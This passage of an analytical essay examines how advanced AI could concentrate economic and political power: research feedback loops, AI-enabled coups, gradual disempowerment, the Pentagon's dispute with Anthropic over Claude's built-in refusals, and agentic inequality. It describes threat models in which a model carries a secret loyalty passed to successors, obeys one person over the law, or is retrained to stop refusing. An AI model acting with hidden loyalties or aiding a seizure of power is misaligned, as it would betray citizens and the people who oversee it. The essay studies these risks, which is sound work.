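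In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Of 18 employees it surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. But the company's index of model capabilities had recently risen between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date used to separate the two periods. Anthropic attributed the rise to causes other than AI's help with research, but said it was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

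Google DeepMind's public statements seem to conflict. In October 2026 it found no significant speed-up, based on its own capability index, which had risen at a steady rate. It credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

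Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep a steady pace. Faster releases also need not mean faster progress, because each release may contain a smaller improvement. But the October finding deserves more weight as evidence of acceleration, because DeepMind based it on a measured trend rather than one executive's judgement.

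### How strong the feedback would have to be

Suppose each new generation of models makes research s times as fast, while the next improvement is d times as hard to find. Each generation then takes d/s times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if s is greater than d. If both are 1.5, AI contributes a great deal and progress stays steady, which is one way to reconcile DeepMind's two statements. If s is 1.3 and d is 1.5, each generation takes about 15 percent longer than the last.

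If s is 2, d is 1.5 and the first generation takes 6 months, the next four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. Economists call such growth explosive, and Hadfield and Koh note that modern growth models predict it unless returns to research fall steeply. In practice, chip supply and the time experiments take would slow it down.

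Feedback of this kind does not by itself lengthen a lead in time, but it makes the same lead cover more progress. A competitor that follows the same path four months behind the leader gets the same speed-up from each generation, so it stays four months behind. That lead equals two thirds of a generation when the leader finishes the 6-month generation, and almost two generations when it finishes the 1.9-month one.

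For the lead to last, s must therefore stay above d, and the competitor must be unable to shorten the four months. The competitor could shorten them by hiring the leader's researchers, copying published methods, distilling the leader's model or buying more computing power. Leads are currently short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lambert considers it overblown to claim that self-improvement will give the leaders an unassailable advantage.

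Anthropic has started to give up a little of this feedback voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Two weeks is a little over a tenth of a four-month lead but about a quarter of a 1.9-month generation, so the wait would set the company back further if progress sped up. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had just finished a round of pretraining and needed the computers for later stages anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. Earlier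 in the year, Quartz reported, Anthropic had warned that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead".

A company that kept its best model entirely for research would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, while competitors that sold theirs could buy more. To benefit overall, it would need the model to speed up its research enough to make up for the lost computing power, or it would need another source of money, such as Google's advertising business. The company would lose less money if it sold each model after a few months of private use. It would still earn most of the revenue, and competitors' researchers would get each model only when the next one was nearly ready.

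## How could this concentrate political power?

Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people and to get someone to carry them out. Samuel Insull had both political power and market power, but a company can have one without the other. A supplier could sell its AI agents at almost no profit and still have them drafting regulations in twenty ministries. TSMC has a near-monopoly in advanced chips, but it was the US government that used this position against Huawei.

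An agent that does the work of an official or a soldier concentrates political power by removing someone who might have refused to cooperate. Rulers might replace such people for that reason, or employers might do so just to save money. Many organisations might also come to rely on agents from one supplier, which could then influence all of them.

### Rulers who need fewer people

An unlawful order usually needs many people to carry it out. Suppose it needs ten officials, each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the order is carried out about 35 percent of the time. If AI agents that never refuse replace eight of them, that rises to 81 percent.

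In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to seizures of power. Coups have always needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside, and they describe three ways AI could make that help unnecessary. A head of state could have military and government systems built to obey one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. This last route is more likely if research feedback gives one developer a long lead.

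This would work only if AI can do what soldiers and officials do, governments hand that work over, and the systems obey the small group without anyone stopping them in time. Handing over armed force is the least certain step. In late 2026, AI agents were reliable mainly at short, well-documented office jobs. To hold a capital city, plotters would need machines that move and fight, as well as fuel, spare parts and repair crews. Generals and ministers would also have good reasons to object to an army that obeys one person. But plotters would not have to replace everybody, and much surveillance and administration is office work.

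Rulers also need people to pay taxes. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, and many of these countries neglect their citizens. The "intelligence curse" is the argument that AI would have a similar effect. If AI did most of the work, governments would collect their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves by producing taxable workers, so governments would stop investing in them.

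This argument assumes that AI replaces most labour instead of making it more valuable, that a few companies and governments control the income, and that rulers spend money on people mainly because they profit from it. The last assumption is the most doubtful. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly over $8,000 of resource revenue per person in the two decades to 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to how much rulers fear revolt. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, put much of the income into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion.

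A democracy could likewise tax AI companies and spend the money on its citizens. People who take the intelligence curse seriously reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that automated policing could remove the fear of revolt that made Oman's ruler generous. There is probably time to find out who is right, because rich countries still get most of their revenue by taxing what people earn and spend. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. A steep rise in that share, with income taxes falling, would be an early warning of the curse.

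### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither can run without people's work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 percent, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people.

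Competition could weaken people's economic and political influence. A firm that lets agents make decisions may outperform one that waits for human approval. Workers have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes it more likely that machines will take those jobs. As wages fall, consumers have less say in what firms produce. Firms that profit from the change can spend some of their wealth on influencing the government, which would then need its citizens less for taxes and for staffing the police and army. Each step may look like an improvement, with less crime and corruption and better public services.

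Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In the relative case, people stay well off, perhaps through state payments, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces or what the law requires. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

People who stop being economically useful may not lose their political influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in most rich democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. There has not yet been a democracy in which hardly anybody's work is needed, so the example of pensioners gives only a little reassurance.

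Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also notice what is happening to them, form movements and change laws, so a scenario without serious opposition is a poor guide to how societies behave. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect a country that protects human jobs or human officials to worry about falling behind its rivals, and they expect AI to make protest easier to predict and suppress. Jedlička himself thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict. His criticism makes it less likely that the scenario would unfold smoothly and without opposition, but it doesn't make a good outcome much more likely.

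*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason for doubt. It treats inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them as separate stages, and argues that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions change, which often takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to keep control of their AI systems, because a system nobody can control has little commercial use. More and more jobs would consist of directing and checking AI.

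This disagreement is partly about whether human oversight helps or hurts a firm. If the firm has to pay for its agents' mistakes, as Air Canada did when its chatbot misled a passenger, checking their work can be profitable. If the harm falls on other people, a firm that skips the checks may do better. Liability law could therefore affect the outcome as much as the technology does.

Slow adoption offers less protection against a coup, because an army or police force is a single employer whose commander can order everyone in it to use a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about concentration of power, among other risks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations partly because they think this would concentrate power further.

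Shortages of chips and electricity also slow the replacement of workers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats such limits as a sign that AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies, in which use spread widely while production stayed concentrated. But shortages give political influence to whoever controls the supply. A government that decides which companies get chips may gain more power when chips are scarce than when they are plentiful.

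### One supplier inside many organisations

Suppose twenty government agencies use the same agent to sort complaints, and an update makes it slightly more likely to mark complaints about the police as unfounded. To get this result from human staff, someone would have to persuade people in all twenty agencies, and one of them would probably reveal it. A single change by the supplier is enough to produce it in the agent, and that change might even be an accident of training.

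For such influence to become political power, many important organisations must rely on one supplier, the supplier must be able to change how its agents behave, and customers must be unable to notice the change or leave. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that customers who use a model through the supplier's API may have little control over updates. The assumption that customers cannot leave is harder to defend, because most large companies already use or test several suppliers' models. Agencies that compared two suppliers' agents on the same complaints would also have a good chance of noticing the bias.

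An organisation that runs an open-weight model can avoid unwanted updates, because its copy changes only when the organisation changes it. But open weights also help a ruler who wants obedient agents. Once someone has retrained the model to stop refusing requests, the ruler no longer needs the supplier's cooperation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. *The Volokh Conspiracy's D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation (2026)* reproduces a court order that quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic refused to permit Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass domestic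 surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The department cancelled its contracts with the company, started removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic on military work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

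In September the D.C. Circuit upheld one designation, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and blocks specific tasks, such as making biological weapons. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way. The majority therefore accepted that Anthropic's influence over its model's behaviour was a security risk, and found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its political views.

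The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic said this meant hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority required no bad motive, only the ability to control how the product works. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She thought the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable.

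A power company never had this kind of influence over its users. It could raise its rates or cut off a factory, but its current ran any motor, whatever the factory made. To stop a customer from making artillery shells, it would have had to find out about them and then cut off power to the whole building. Anthropic can sell a model that will write an army's reports but not choose its targets, and it does not have to watch the army to enforce this, because the restriction is built into the model.

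The military also depended on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, according to the order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces. A factory needed only more of the same current from its power company. The judges worried about the model itself as well as Anthropic's intentions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those concerns would apply equally to a model whose supplier allowed every lawful use.

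The dispute is good evidence against the claim that suppliers gain little control over their users' affairs, but the control was limited. Anthropic could refuse to help with certain tasks but could not tell the military what to do instead, and it lost the customer when it held to its refusal. The department was not completely free to leave either, and it could not switch nearly as fast as a factory with its own generator could have. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

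The case also shows how much power a state has over a company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and struck down the other designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The court also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic's products and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company.

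On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Developers could build such refusals into the model, but the D.C. Circuit treated built-in refusals as a security risk. Both views are reasonable. A general can't rely on a system that might stop in the middle of an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide which operations go ahead. But if agents obey every order that a minister calls lawful, a ruler who wants to break the law has fewer people to persuade. Legislation could settle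 some of this by fixing in advance what no military system may do, so that the limits don't depend on one company's terms of service or one minister's wishes.

### Cheap agents for people with little power

Agents could also give ordinary people some of the help that only large organisations can afford today. Sharp and colleagues use "agentic inequality" for the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people differ in their access to agents, or in how good or numerous their agents are. They think agents could widen or narrow existing gaps. An agent could fill in a benefits claim, spot a misleading price or negotiate a bill. A small campaign could use agents to draft policy proposals, and a start-up could do work that used to need a large staff.

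The benefits are most secure where nobody is competing. A family that receives a payment it is entitled to is better off regardless of what agents other people have. But in a lawsuit or a planning dispute, the other side has agents too. Suppose a tenants' group can afford 10 agents and a property developer can afford 1,000. If the price falls by nine tenths, the group can afford 100 and the developer 10,000, which is still a hundred times as many.

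How much that ratio matters depends on the task. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which very similar agents soon began to repeat each other's work, while groups of varied, individually weaker agents sometimes did better than a single stronger one. If 100 agents can find nearly every legal argument that 10,000 would find, the tenants are at little disadvantage. But the developer benefits directly from having more agents if it uses them to flood a public consultation with comments.

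When agents negotiate with each other, their quality could matter more than their number, because a company's better agent might outbargain customers' free ones many thousands of times a day. People with few alternatives would also suffer most when a service failed or got worse. Sharp and colleagues present most of this as a possibility, since few people have yet measured such negotiations outside the laboratory. They suggest comparing free and premium agents in controlled negotiations, which would be fairly easy to do.

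As a remedy, governments could guarantee everyone a reasonably good agent. Sharp and colleagues warn that doing this through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. It would also put one supplier's system between millions of citizens and their government. Vouchers that people could spend on any approved agent would avoid much of this problem.

Even widely available AI agents would do little to stop a coup once it had begun, but they would help more beforehand. For example, a newspaper with five reporters could use them to search thousands of public contracts for signs that a leader was buying systems that only the leader's office could control.

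### Which countries would gain

Technological revolutions can also shift political power between countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tests two explanations of how this happens. In the older explanation, a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting large profits while its lead lasts. Ding argues that the benefits of general-purpose technologies instead take decades to arrive and come from many industries, so the country that adopts them most widely across its economy gains the most, even if another country leads in inventing them.

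Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it spread machinery through more of its economy than its rivals did, helped by a large supply of skilled mechanics. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across more industries and became the leading economy. In the late twentieth century, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers in the American economy. In each case, the successful country's schools and training systems produced many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant ones.

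Three cases are too few to rule out other causes, such as America's size and natural resources. But Ding's explanation fits well with Bresnahan and Greenstein's findings on co-invention, since somebody has to adapt the technology to each workplace.

Agents could do part of that adapting. Sharp and colleagues think specialised technical skill may matter less as people learn to delegate complex tasks in ordinary language, and they note how quickly ChatGPT has grown in low- and middle-income countries. Suppose one country's AI raises output by 13 percent wherever people use it, and a second country's weaker AI raises it by 10 percent. If the first country uses AI in a fifth of its economy and the second in half, the first gains 2.6 percent and the second 5 percent. The country that uses AI more widely gains more, as Ding would expect. If agents then make adoption so easy that both countries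 reach 80 percent, the country with the better AI gains more, at 10.4 percent compared with 8 percent.

Ding's finding that wide use matters could therefore hold even if his explanation of how countries achieve it no longer does. Engineers would no longer determine how fast the technology spreads, but countries would still differ in how quickly their managers reorganise work, whether their hospitals and tax offices keep usable records, and how much people trust the results. Those differences could easily be as large as the old gaps in engineering education, and agents have so far done less to reduce them.

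A country would also need enough chips and electricity to run the agents, or permission to use someone else's. If it replaced missing engineers with foreign agents, it could lose access to them, whereas France could not have cut Britain off from its own mechanics. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might allow only weaker versions of their best agents to be exported, much as they already restrict exports of advanced chips. A country that followed Ding's advice and spread AI through its whole economy could grow much richer yet become easier for a foreign government to threaten. Running open-weight models on domestic computers would reduce that danger, though the country might have to accept somewhat weaker agents.
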